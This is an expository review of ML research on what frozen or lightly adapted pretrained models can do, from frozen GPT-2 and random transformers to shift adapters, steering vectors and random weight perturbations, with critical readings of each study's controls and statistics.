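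The photographs were real, so the encoder cannot have improved by getting used to simulated images. It had learned features useful for control that ordinary pretraining had not supplied, at least not in a usable form. With only 96 attempts per controller, differences of a few points mean little, but a rise of 18 points is unlikely to be chance. Also training the encoder during the final stage worked better still, with 56.3% success even without the first stage.

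Pretraining remains valuable for these robots. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same architectures from random weights, performance fell sharply in both simulators.

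## Text-trained transformers applied to bits, images and robot control

A frozen network can be useful even if it was never trained. In reservoir computing, researchers feed data into a fixed network with random connections and train only a linear readout on its internal state. The random connections mix each input with traces of earlier ones in many non-linear ways, and the readout can often combine these mixtures to solve a task, such as forecasting a chaotic time series. The reservoir can also be a physical system. One group recognised patterns from ripples in a bucket of water, which had not learned the task beforehand. When a frozen language model solves a task through a small trained interface, pretraining may likewise have contributed little.

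Researchers have studied this with tasks far from language, where the model is unlikely to have picked up the answers from its training text.

### GPT-2 with its main layers frozen

*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* tested the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, on data other than text. The researchers froze all the attention and feed-forward layers and trained four parts:

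- a new linear input layer
- a new linear output layer, applied at the last position
- the position embeddings, which are vectors that mark where each token stands
- the scale and shift of the normalisation steps inside the model

For a task with small photographs, the trained parts have about 107,000 parameters, or 0.086% of the model. None of these parts moves information between positions, so if a photograph enters as patches of 4 × 4 pixels, only the frozen attention can relate one patch to another.

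There were seven tasks. In bit memory, the model saw five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and had to restore it. In XOR, it had to report where two five-bit strings differed. ListOps asks for the value of nested expressions, such as the maximum of 4, 3 and the minimum of 2 and 3. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of photographs in ten classes, which the model received either in patches or as single grey pixels. The last task was to assign a protein to one of 1,195 folds. These are the accuracies in percent:

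| Task | Frozen, pretrained | Frozen, random weights | Fully trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100 | 75.8 | 100 |
| XOR | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps | 38.4 | 34.3 | 38 |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 91.7 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 68.2 | 61.7 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-10, single pixels | 38.6 | 36.1 | 42 |
| Protein folds | 12.7 | 9.3 | 9 |

The researchers took the first and last columns as evidence that the frozen layers perform computation that does not depend on the type of data. But the last column mixes different models. Three of its figures come from transformers with only three layers, because larger ones were hard to train on such small datasets, and three come from other groups' publications.

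The random network matched the pretrained one on XOR. On bit memory it seems to have recalled nothing, since it scored about 75%, which a model could get by copying the visible bits and guessing the rest. When the researchers instead drew random weights with the same mean and standard deviation as each layer of the pretrained GPT-2, accuracy rose to 100% on bit memory, 97.2% on MNIST and 37.4% on ListOps, close to the pretrained model each time. On CIFAR-10 patches it fell to 56.5%. On the first three of these tasks, much of the apparent benefit of pretraining may come from the size of the weights rather than anything more specific they encode.

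Language was not essential either. A GPT-2 trained only on bit memory and then frozen scored 97.8% on MNIST.

Much of the performance also came from training the normalisation parameters. With random layers and only the output layer trained, accuracy on XOR was 50%, which is chance level. Training the normalisation parameters as well raised it to 100%. The comparison between pretrained and random weights still holds, at least on CIFAR-10, where freezing the normalisation parameters lowered both models' accuracy by 6.7 points and left the gap between them at 6.5 points.

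### After tuning the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The original experiments used 0.001 for every task except protein folds. *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best rate for each model on separate validation data, and averaged three runs. It also fixed two errors in the ListOps data. The original software had cut expressions of up to 2,000 tokens to 512 and dropped the closing brackets, which made the long expressions impossible to solve.

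| Accuracy (%) | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10, patches | CIFAR-10, single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pretrained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| All weights trained, from random | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| All weights trained, from pretrained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Rothermel and colleagues show that at lower learning rates, training every weight from scratch beats the frozen pretrained model on all four tasks, by 0.2 points on MNIST and by 7 to 12 points on the others. The original rate of 0.001 is just below the point where the fully trained models' performance collapses. The claim that freezing does not hurt performance was therefore an artefact of that learning rate.

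Pretrained frozen weights still outperformed random ones on every task, but the size of the advantage changed substantially. On MNIST it shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5 because the random network improved from 91.7% to 98.0%. On single pixels it grew from 2.5 points to 10.5. A random control therefore also needs its own tuned learning rate, since the comparison can otherwise overstate or understate the importance of pretraining.

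Pretraining also helped in some cases when all the weights were trained. With images input one pixel at a time, starting from GPT-2's weights gave 67.8% accuracy, compared with 62.0% from random weights. There was no similar gain on ListOps or on CIFAR-10 images split into patches.

### How much a random transformer can do

These experiments used a random network as a baseline. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) studied such networks directly. They built transformers with two random, frozen layers and trained only the embeddings (the vectors for tokens and positions) and the output layer.

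With activations of 1,024 numbers, these models reached 100% on four tasks: addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance, and a recall task. In the recall task, the input lists up to 30 marker-value pairs, then repeats one marker, and the model must return its value. The scores are medians over ten random initialisations.

Size matters much more for random transformers than for trained ones. With activations of 16 numbers, the random transformer got 1.3% of the modular additions right, while a fully trained one got 97.2%. Training the input layer also matters. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, as in reservoir computing, the large random model scored 0.4% on new modular additions and 17.7% on recall.

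Their explanation is that a wide random network contains many computations, each active when the inputs lie along particular directions. Training the embeddings moves the tokens into a small set of directions where the network already computes what the task needs. Each attention step has several parallel units, called heads, that separately select which positions to read. In one random model trained on recall, a head in the first layer linked each value to the marker before it, and a head in the second layer led from the repeated marker to its value. Fully trained transformers solve such tasks with a similar arrangement.

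In one sense, these capabilities were latent in the random model, because it could do the task once someone found the right encoding. But if random weights are enough for a task, a frozen language model's success on it is not evidence that the model learned anything relevant in pretraining.

Random transformers with trained embeddings can do only some tasks. Zhong and Andreas tested whether models with 128-dimensional activations could memorise 262,144 arbitrary associations. A fully trained transformer stored 80.5% of them, and a random one with trained embeddings stored 4.5%. The random models also wrote mostly grammatical but incoherent children's stories, and they failed to closely imitate networks whose activations had more than about a dozen dimensions. Success with frozen pretrained weights is therefore more informative about pretraining when a task needs a lot of stored information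 or many dimensions at once.

### Bit patterns through six layers of Gemma 4

Bektursun applied the idea to a much larger model. Most of the experiments use a frozen slice of Gemma 4 31B, layers 24 to 29 of 60, which holds 2.93 billion weights. A fixed step between the trained input layer and this slice rescales the data to match the statistics of Gemma's activations on English prose.

The main result on bit patterns is for associative recall. In the usual form of this task, the model sees a list of random patterns, then one of them again, and has to produce the pattern that followed it. At length 30, the frozen slice got 5.05% of the bits wrong, while a transformer trained from scratch got 43.95% wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The main text attributes the frozen result to an interface with 113,000 parameters. But the appendix lists that interface with only three Gemma layers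 and an error of 5.7%, and lists about 500,000 parameters for the thin interface used with all six layers. The difference between the 5.05% and 5.7% errors is too small to affect the argument.

The comparison matches only the number of trained weights, although it is described as one of matched capacity. The transformer trained from scratch had 6.36 million trained weights, about as many as the largest standard interface, and no frozen layers. It learned lists of length 4 but performed at chance from length 8 onwards.

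This failure probably isn't due to a lack of capacity. Bektursun also trained a transformer with 5.27 million weights to imitate the frozen slice's activations while learning the task. In one run, its error at length 30 was 0.051 with imitation and 0.408 without. A small transformer can therefore represent a good solution that ordinary training did not find. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input step by step, closed the gap on list lengths that occurred in training. Frozen Gemma's lead on this task thus depends partly on which network it is compared with and how that network was trained.

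Bektursun reports no test of a frozen random network on associative recall, although Zhong and Andreas's random transformers solved a similar task perfectly. Their models could learn a separate vector for every symbol, whereas a linear interface has to encode arbitrary bit patterns, so a random slice might fail here. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the 0.0505 is due to pretraining.

Three other tasks do have random controls. In copying, the model repeats a bit string. In Rule 90, each bit in a row becomes the XOR of its two neighbours. The table gives errors per bit at length 30, with two figures for frozen random networks, one for each run.

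| Task | Frozen Gemma | Frozen random transformer | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | 0.0505 | not reported | 0.4395 |
| Copying | 0.181 | 0.283 and 0.308 | 0.068 |
| Binary addition | 0.209 | 0.380 and 0.379 | 0.195 (LSTM) |
| Rule 90 | 0.252 | 0.474 and 0.493 | 0.164 |
| Matching two kinds of brackets | 0.027 | not reported | 0.0011 |

Pretrained weights did better than random ones on all three tasks that had a random-weight control, so pretraining probably contributed something. But a small network trained from scratch did better than frozen Gemma on the same tasks. Rule 90 is a partial exception, because at length 20, the longest in training, frozen Gemma's error was 0.0001 and the from-scratch transformer's was 0.0217.

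Standard transformers divide attention scores by the square root of a head's width, but Gemma does not. With random weights, this makes each position attend almost entirely to one other position. Bektursun therefore rejected a randomised Gemma as a test of architecture alone and used a six-layer random transformer with the standard scaling as the control. On Rule 90 at length 10, however, the rejected network had an error of 0.278, lower than its replacement's 0.422 and 0.462. Pretrained Gemma's error was 0.000, so it outperformed both controls, but the size of the gap depends on the kind of random network.

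The experiments also lack a control with random weights that have the same mean and spread as the pretrained ones. On bit memory, GPT-2 had done as well with such weights as with its pretrained ones. Another weakness, given what Rothermel and colleagues found about learning rates, is that the bit tasks generally used only one, 0.0003, although the from-scratch transformer had a choice of two.

The frozen slice was unsuitable for some tasks. It predicted the next states of the Game of Life, a two-dimensional grid of cells, with an error of 0.213, compared with 0.050 for an LSTM. On a standard chaotic time series, its error was 0.122, compared with 0.051 for a classical reservoir, which has random connections and a trained readout.

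### Robot control with one frozen layer

The largest reported effect of pretraining comes from a simulated robot arm that handles cubes, with a controller trained only on recorded data. Bektursun used only layer 26 of a text-trained transformer, kept its 488 million weights frozen, and trained small networks around it to evaluate and choose actions. The arm succeeded in 60.22% of attempts, compared with 0.89% when the same layer had random weights. In a single run, a random layer with standard attention scaling scored 0%.

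The same study also tested layer 24 on a second manipulation task from the same benchmark, and layers 25 to 29 on a simulated walking robot.

| Task | Pretrained weights | Random weights | A published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes (% success) | 60.2 | 0.9 | 74 |
| Second manipulation task (% success) | 97.3 | 86.9 | 93 |
| Walking (score) | 77.8 | 63.1 | 74.0 |

Random weights are nearly useless for the cubes but reach 87% on the second task. The other two rows show that a controller of this kind does not always need pretraining to work.

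The 60% is an average of three runs that differed only in their random seed. Two peaked at 96% and 88%, while the third never got above 24% and ended at 0%, which gives a standard deviation of 46 points. Three runs with this much variation cannot establish the size of the gap, although no random run came close to the two good ones. Results at layer 24 varied less, with a lower average of 42.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

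The cube figures average the last three evaluations of each run. The walking and bit-task results come from each run's best checkpoint, which overstates the performance of every method, especially unstable ones. On the walking task, the final checkpoints of identically configured runs scored from 0.1 to 61.9. The walking score in the table also comes from the best of several slices. The frozen slice did not transfer to two other robot tasks. On a running robot, it scored 37.7, compared with 42.6 for the earlier transformer method, and on a hopping robot its performance collapsed during training.

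All of this comes from one independent researcher working on one model, and it needs replication. Bektursun also seems to be wrong that Gemma 4 31B was pretrained only on text, because NVIDIA's page for the instruction-tuned version lists images and audio among the pretraining data. The results therefore don't show that text alone produced weights that are useful for robots, although joint angles and random bit strings are still very different from any of the listed data.

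### What removing an attention head can show

Bektursun looked for attention heads that matter both in English and in the new tasks, to find out what the pretrained weights contribute. Bektursun scored each of the slice's 192 heads on how strongly it attends to other forms or occurrences of the current word in 95 English sentences. Head 28 of layer 26 ranked fourth.

In one trained cube controller, setting this head's output to zero lowered success from 63.3% to 10.0% over 30 attempts. Removing head 5 of the same layer, which scores low on English, lowered success only to 46.7%. This seems to suggest that a head that matches words in English is also important for controlling the robot.

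Further checks weaken that interpretation. The ratio averaged 1.8 over five retrained controllers (p = 0.039). Three other heads in the layer mattered more than head 28, and removing a head lowered performance by 26 points on average. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the comparison used heads with output weights of similar size. Within layer 26, heads with higher English scores tended to matter less for the cubes.

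The evidence is better across the whole slice. Bektursun removed each head in turn and tested the model on copying, associative recall, addition and Rule 90. Five heads ranked first or second in importance on at least one of these tasks, and four of them were among the 38 heads with the highest English scores. If English scores were unrelated to importance, an overlap that large would have a probability of 0.006. The study's headline figure of 0.0013 leaves out the fifth head, which ranked 114th on English. A more cautious test, which allows for other choices of score and cut-off, gives 0.013.

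Even so, other heads are also involved. When only these four were active, performance on every task fell to chance or very near it. Removing just these four raised the error on associative recall only from 0.05 to 0.07, so other heads can perform the same function.

This kind of ablation also can't show that pretraining was necessary. A controller trained around a random layer would come to depend on some of that layer's heads too, and removing them would hurt performance. In Zhong and Andreas's random transformers, the trained embeddings used particular untrained heads.

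### The comparison that credits pretraining

Comparing frozen layers with a network trained from scratch is the right way to decide whether the frozen layers are worth using, but it doesn't isolate what pretraining put into them. Frozen Gemma differs from the 6.36-million-weight transformer in width, depth and total size as well as pretraining, and only the transformer trained from scratch has to learn how to move information between positions. The result also depends on how well the competing network is trained. Frozen GPT-2 appeared to match a fully trained model when that model's learning rate was poorly chosen, but did worse than it when the learning rate was good.

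Comparing a frozen pretrained model with a frozen random one isolates the effect of pretraining, as long as the architecture, interface and data stay the same and each model gets its own tuned learning rate and several runs. By this standard, the most reliable figures are Rothermel and colleagues' differences of 0.5 to 10.5 points. The 59-point difference on the cubes comes from the right kind of comparison, but there were too few runs to trust its size. The difference between 0.0505 and 0.4395 on associative recall does not measure the effect of pretraining.

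Comparing the pretrained model with one whose random weights have the same scale would separate two ways in which pretraining can help. Pretraining may leave the weights at a size that lets signals pass through many layers, or it may arrange them into computations that the new task can use, and only the second resembles a capability.

Even a large difference between pretrained and random weights would not mean that the model could already do the task. GPT-2 reached 66.3% on CIFAR-10 only after an input layer and a readout were trained on 40,000 labelled photographs. That training produced accuracy 4.5 points higher with GPT-2's frozen layers than with random ones.

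## One constant vector per layer as a substitute for fine-tuning

A trained interface can do much of a task itself, but a shift adapter only adds one fixed vector to each layer, so the model still reads ordinary text and answers through its own output layer. Gröger and colleagues found that this was enough to match LoRA on 17 standard benchmarks. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining.

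They tested 18 language models from seven families, with 0.5 to 27 billion weights. The 17 tasks have labelled answers and range from sorting news articles by topic to graduate exam questions. Nine other benchmarks test behaviours. Four are traits, such as answering in French or like a pirate, and three are transformations of the input, such as returning its last word. The last two are mappings, a letter cipher and a lookup table with arbitrary entries.

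### Splitting an adaptation into two parts

Any form of fine-tuning changes the activations a model computes for an input x. Gröger and colleagues measure the change at each layer:

F(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_base(x)

Let F̄ be the average of F(x) over many inputs. This is the shared part of the change. What remains for a particular input, F̃(x) = F(x) − F̄, is the input-specific part. The squared length of the change, called its energy, is then

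|F(x)|² = |F̄|² + 2 F̄ · F̃(x) + |F̃(x)|²

F̃(x) averages to zero by construction, so the middle term disappears in the average over inputs:

mean of |F(x)|² = |F̄|² + mean of |F̃(x)|²

Suppose training moves one activation by (3, 1) and another by (3, −1). The shared part is the mean, (3, 0), which has an energy (squared length) of 9. The input-specific parts, (0, 1) and (0, −1), each have an energy of 1. The shared part therefore accounts for 90% of each change's energy.

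For rank-8 LoRAs on the 17 tasks, the shared part accounted for 83% of the energy. The cosine between each input's change and the shared part averaged 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. But an untrained LoRA with random weights averaged 0.84, probably because the activations of different inputs have a large component in common, so almost any addition to the weights moves them in similar directions. The split measures how large the shared part is, but not whether it improves the answers.

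### Keeping one part and removing the other

LoRA adds ΔW z(x) to the output of a weight matrix, where z(x) is the matrix's input and ΔW is the trained product BA. If μ is the average of z(x) over held-out inputs, the addition also splits in two:

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

Gröger and colleagues measured μ at the last input position. They then replaced LoRA's whole addition with ΔW μ at every position, so that it added the same vector for every input. In a second test, they subtracted ΔW μ from LoRA's addition, leaving only the part that varies.

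On the 17 tasks, the shared part alone retained 85% of LoRA's gain in accuracy, and LoRA without the shared part retained 61%. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because an answer is either right or wrong. If the two parts together push an answer well past the point where it becomes right, either may be enough by itself, and the answer then counts toward both figures.

The shared part is therefore sufficient for most of the gain but not necessary for it. Removing it in other ways reduced the gain even less. When the team estimated separate averages for the last position and the earlier ones, and subtracted each only at the positions it was estimated for, the model kept 84% of the gain. When they removed everything LoRA added along the shared direction, it kept 75%.

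The ranking also depends on which positions are used to estimate the average, μ. When μ was taken over all prompt positions, the shared part alone retained 70% of the gain and the remainder retained 93%. The claim that LoRA relies mainly on a constant is therefore less secure than the claim that a constant can produce most of the gain.

The shared part mattered more for the behaviours. It retained 86% of the gain by itself, while LoRA without the shared part retained 33% on the traits, 57% on the transformations and 26% on the maps.

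### Training the constant vector directly

If a constant is enough, researchers should be able to train one without first training a LoRA. A shift adapter replaces the activation after layer ℓ with

h_ℓ(x) + b_ℓ

and trains only the vectors b_ℓ. Where the adapter adds a vector, the difference between two inputs stays the same:

(h(x₁) + b) − (h(x₂) + b) = h(x₁) − h(x₂)

Any new difference between the answers must therefore come from the way later frozen layers process the shifted activations. For example, suppose a unit in a later layer passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. If two texts give it −1 and −3, it outputs 0 for both. If the adapter adds 2, the unit receives 1 and −1, and outputs 1 and 0. The rest of the model can now use a difference between the texts, even though the constant contains no information about either one.

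Ignoring the final normalisation, a constant vector added after the last layer adds a fixed offset to each token's logit. A shift adapter can therefore make the same correction as the fitted cut-off that stopped Qwen3-0.6B from always answering YES. Some of the adapter's gain on classification tasks may come from this correction. One could measure how much by fitting such offsets to the unadapted model's logits.

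These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the 18 models, from a comparison that included full fine-tuning:

| Task | Prompted model | Shift adapter | Rank-8 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of an article (DBpedia) | 51.1 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) | 59.4 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 67.3 |
| Continuing a passage (HellaSwag) | 63.2 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 77.5 |
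| Medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) | 50.8 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.9 |
| Questions in 14 subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 30.8 | 42.3 | 43.1 | 37.6 |
| Graduate questions (SuperGPQA) | 20.5 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 23.6 |
| All 17 tasks | 62.0 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 71.8 |

In the main comparison, which used a separate set of runs, the shift adapter scored 0.746, the rank-8 LoRA 0.745 and the prompted model 0.620. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rank-8 LoRA trains more than 200 times as many parameters as the shift adapter. LoRA's average accuracy varied by only 0.003 between rank 1, which trains 1.2 million parameters on that model, and rank 64, which trains 74 million.

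The two methods also solved largely the same questions. When one method solved a question that the prompted model got wrong, the other solved it 82% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two shift adapters trained with different random seeds agreed about as often, at 85%. The shift vectors and the shared part of LoRA pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.64, compared with 0.06 for an untrained LoRA.

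An adapter trained on one task did not improve accuracy on the others. It fell by 0.4 points on average, the same as with a random vector of equal size.

The prompted model scored 62.0% without worked examples, and a better prompt can close some of the gap. On four of the tasks, adding four examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 7 points on average, while LoRA raised it by 17.

### How strong the fine-tuning baseline was

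Surprisingly, full fine-tuning scored below both smaller methods. It could reach any solution that LoRA finds by adding the same product BA to the weights, so its lower score must come from how training went.

Gröger and colleagues chose a learning rate for each method, model and task, so they avoided the mistake that Rothermel and colleagues found in the experiments on frozen GPT-2. But fine-tuning lasted only 500 steps, or 2,000 examples at the default batch size of four, and several of the datasets are much larger.

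The number format may also have held it back. The team trained in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. The training algorithm, AdamW, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and five of the six rates they tried were 0.00003 or lower. If the software also stored the weights in bfloat16, rounding would erase most changes of that size to a weight near 0.02. A shift adapter's numbers start at zero, where bfloat16 can represent much smaller changes.

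Training many weights does not seem harmful in itself. On the traits, the team also trained the same matrices as LoRA but without the low-rank restriction, and the gain was almost the same as LoRA's (0.437 and 0.442).

On some tasks, fine-tuning can do much better than methods that rely on a frozen model's activations. *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer* (O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia, 2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older text model, to recognise emotions in tweets, and it reached 91.4%. A linear probe on the frozen model reached 58.9%, and a linear map trained from the frozen model's activations to the fine-tuned model's last layer reached 66.0%. A shift adapter might do better than these two readouts because, unlike them, it can change what the frozen model computes.

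There is good evidence that a constant vector matches LoRA in short training runs, but only weak evidence that it matches or beats full fine-tuning. LoRA might outperform the constant vector in longer runs because it has more capacity to learn from additional examples.

### A cipher and a lookup table

The two maps test whether a constant vector is too simple to teach a model something new. The cipher replaces the first letter of the input according to an arbitrary key. The lookup table maps the input's first letter to one of 26 unrelated words. Pretraining cannot have taught the model either set of pairs, but shift adapters trained on 400 examples got 80% right on the cipher and 86% on the table.

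The vectors could also store larger tables. With them, the model got an average of 99 of 100 entries right, 216 of 300, and 115 of 500, while a rank-1 LoRA got about 475 of 500. One constant vector per layer can therefore store about 200 arbitrary associations, so success with such vectors does not by itself show that the model already had everything it needed.

Gröger and colleagues reply that the model already had the ability to look up an entry, and that training supplied only the entries. To separate the two, they averaged 24 shift adapters trained on different tables. The entries should mostly cancel out in the average, leaving what the adapters share. With this average alone, models responded with an invented entry in 98% of cases. The team then trained a second set of vectors to store a particular table. The model still wrote ordinary text when given only these vectors, but adding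 the average made it return entries from that table about 99% of the time.

The success rate was 77% with an average from 24 other tables, which the second vectors had not been trained to work with. The lookup operation therefore transfers between tables, though imperfectly.

The reply also relies on their test on new inputs, which distinguishes what they call an actualised capability from memorised content. A shift adapter trained on 8 of the table's 26 letters answered 28% of prompts that began with those letters and 0.1% of prompts that began with other letters. On the traits, where every test prompt was new, training on 8 examples gave 59% of the gain from training on 80.

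This distinction identifies a memorised table, but it does not rule out teaching. DBpedia has only 14 topic labels, so a shift adapter could easily learn from examples which label goes with which kind of article. It could then apply these associations to articles it has never seen, and the result would count as actualised under the test. The traits are safer examples of elicitation because the training answers came from the same model with an instruction in its prompt, so the model could already produce them.

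### Predicting success from the unadapted model

If a shift adapter can only use what a model already computes, a linear probe should predict which tasks it will work on. Gröger and colleagues tested this on six rules, each of which assigns one of three answers to a list of 1 to 12 made-up words. For each rule, they fitted a probe to the unadapted model's activations and trained a shift adapter, usually on 10,000 lists. None of the words in the test lists appeared in training. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, and the table shows the range over four models.

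| Rule | Readout | Shift adapter |
|---|---|---|
| First letter, by an arbitrary table | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Number of words, by an arbitrary table | 0.87–0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Number of words, remainder after division by 3 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Number of letters, remainder after division by 3 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.31–0.35 |
| Number of vowels, remainder after division by 3 | 0.34–0.40 | 0.36–0.40 |
| Random labels | 0.33–0.35 | 0.33–0.38 |

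The readout recovered the answer for every rule that the shift adapter learned. The two methods' accuracies had a correlation of 0.98 across the 24 combinations of rule and model. The correlation is high mostly because the results fall into two groups, with each method either doing well on a rule or staying near chance.

On the vowel rule, a rank-64 LoRA reached 0.55 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.52 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the shift adapter reached only 0.37 and 0.36. This supports using a constant vector as a more restrictive test than LoRA.

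But the arbitrary tables show a weakness in the definition of an actualised capability. The shift adapter applied them almost perfectly to lists of new words, although the tables cannot have been in the pretraining data. The model evidently represents the number of words, and training attaches an answer to each of the 12 possible numbers. An adapter can even learn the rule about remainders without division, as a table with 12 entries. These results are evidence that the pretrained model represents the relevant property, but the complete rule may still come from training.

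A failed shift adapter is also hard to interpret. In an earlier experiment on ordinary instructions with far fewer training examples, the adapter did not learn the remainder of the word count on any model tested. A readout's accuracy also depends on the token position where it is applied. At the first token of the input, the readout recovered the first-letter rule without error, but at the last token it was right at most 30% of the time.

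### When abilities appear during pretraining

OLMo-2-7B is an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters and LoRAs on 15 of these checkpoints to find out when each ability becomes available. The table gives average accuracy on the 17 tasks for seven checkpoints. Always choosing the most common answer gives 30% accuracy.

| Checkpoint | Prompted model | Shift adapter | Rank-8 LoRA |
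|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| 9 billion | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| 105 billion | 33 | 45 | 45 |
| 449 billion | 47 | 65 | 65 |
| 3,896 billion | 56 | 72 | 72 |
| Released base model | 62 | 74 | 74 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 63 | 73 | 73 |

After 9 billion tokens, the adapters helped only on the three text-classification tasks, where the shift adapter raised average accuracy from 57% to 86%. By 105 billion tokens, accuracy on four more tasks was higher than always giving the most common answer would achieve, and by 449 billion this was true of all but one of the 17 tasks. With a shift adapter, the checkpoint at 449 billion tokens was more accurate than the finished base model with a prompt alone. Instruction tuning did not raise the accuracy the adapters could reach.

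The model may have the relevant knowledge before these dates. Most of the tasks are multiple choice, and an early checkpoint may contain the facts without being able to compare four options and choose a label. He et al. likewise found that probes could identify a subject's grammatical number before Pythia's output layer used it.

A test on writing systems gives clearer evidence that LoRA can teach what a constant vector cannot. The team trained adapters to make OLMo-2 answer in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai, and counted a script as a success if it appeared in most of 40 new answers.

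| Scripts produced, of 42 | 9 billion tokens | 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full rank-8 LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| Shared part of the LoRA alone | 0 | 37–40 |
| Shift adapter | 7–8 | 38–41 |

At the 9-billion-token checkpoint, the LoRA needed both its parts to produce the scripts, but by 105 billion tokens its shared part alone was nearly enough. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the capability forms between these checkpoints. The order was the same in Pythia-12B, where LoRA could produce nearly every script long before a shift adapter could.

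However, a shift adapter can miss behaviour that a prompt elicits. In a separate set of runs at 9 billion tokens, two worked examples in the prompt produced 16 of the scripts, while a shift adapter produced only 5 or 6. The examples make the task easier by giving the model text to imitate. Even so, the dates mark when a constant vector becomes sufficient, and the model may be capable of the behaviour earlier.

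### Steering vectors

Researchers can also look for a useful direction without training. A steering vector is a direction that they extract from a model's activations and add back while the model runs. The usual method compares texts with and without a behaviour:

v = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

h′ = h + αv

To make a model answer in French, for example, researchers might subtract its average activation on English answers from its average on French ones. They then try several values of the strength α. Other methods use the main direction of variation among such differences, or the change in activations caused by adding worked examples to the prompt.

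Gröger and colleagues compared these three methods with the shift adapter on the nine behaviours. They chose the strength on 200 prompts and tested on 800 others. The best extracted vector scored 0.17 on average and the shift adapter 0.68. These are some of the individual scores, where 0 on the traits means no improvement over the original model:

| Behaviour | Best extracted vector | Shift adapter |
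|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Pirate | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Copying the input | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Lookup table | 0.04 | 0.86 |

The average includes the two maps, where training had to supply new content. Without them, the gap is still large, at 0.16 against 0.63.

Extracted vectors probably do worse because they record how activations differ, which may not be the change that produces the behaviour. The difference in activations between French and English answers, for example, also reflects length, vocabulary and any other differences between the texts. Training instead adjusts the vectors in all layers together, according to how each one affects the output.

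The strength also has to be right. The shift adapter kept at least 90% of its gain when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained length, or when rotated by up to 34° in a random direction. At 50°, it kept only half. On the traits and transformations, the direction extracted from worked examples was nearly perpendicular to the trained one, far outside this range. Prompts with worked examples can still work, which suggests they produce similar behaviour through a different mechanism.

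The scores for French and the two personas measure word overlap with reference answers, so they can penalise a good pirate-style answer that uses different words. But the gap also appeared on AxBench, a steering benchmark where another language model rates the answers from 0 to 2. Over 500 concepts, the best extracted vector scored 0.21, the shift adapter 0.87 and LoRA 0.91. So if an extracted steering vector fails to produce a behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

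### Random changes to the weights

A shift adapter learns from examples which direction to take. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, removed even this step by adding random noise to every weight of a pretrained model. If θ is the list of weights, a changed model has the weights

θ′ = θ + σε

where ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and σ sets their size, 0.005 in the main measurements. Let s be a model's score on a task. The density of improved models is the probability that a random change raises the score by at least a margin m:

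δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

One experiment tested 500 random changes to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the share of changed models that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% at 0.5 billion weights to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, it rose from 8% to 60%.

These percentages include models that only match the original, so a model that tolerates noise well can have a high density even if no change improves it. But the density also grew with size when Gan and Isola required a gain of five percentage points. Most of the improved models were specialists. For example, a change that helped with mathematics often hurt chemistry. This specialisation also increased with model size.

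Pretraining was essential, as random search from untrained weights scored close to zero at every size. In a small experiment with curves instead of text, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue waves, straight lines and other shapes. Random changes to this network produced many different continuations, some close to a given test line. Without pretraining, the changes had little effect, and after training on straight lines alone, there was nothing left to improve. Gan and Isola suggest that varied training data may surround a model's weights with useful alternatives.

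The training method based on this generated 5,000 random changes to the model, scored each on 200 training examples, and kept the best 50. The 50 resulting models then voted on each test answer. With the same training compute, the method mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, and evolution strategies, which improve a model through repeated rounds of random changes.

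However, much of the benefit came from voting, since the random method used 50 models while PPO and GRPO normally gave a single answer. With only its best model, the random method did much worse, although still better than the original. When the standard methods also voted over 50 answers, all three reached about 79% on Countdown with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The random method reached 70% in a run with 2,000 changes. Training a single model on the 50 models' answers partly avoids the extra computation of voting. A Qwen2.5-1.5B trained this way scored 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 76.4% for the vote and 58.8% for the original.

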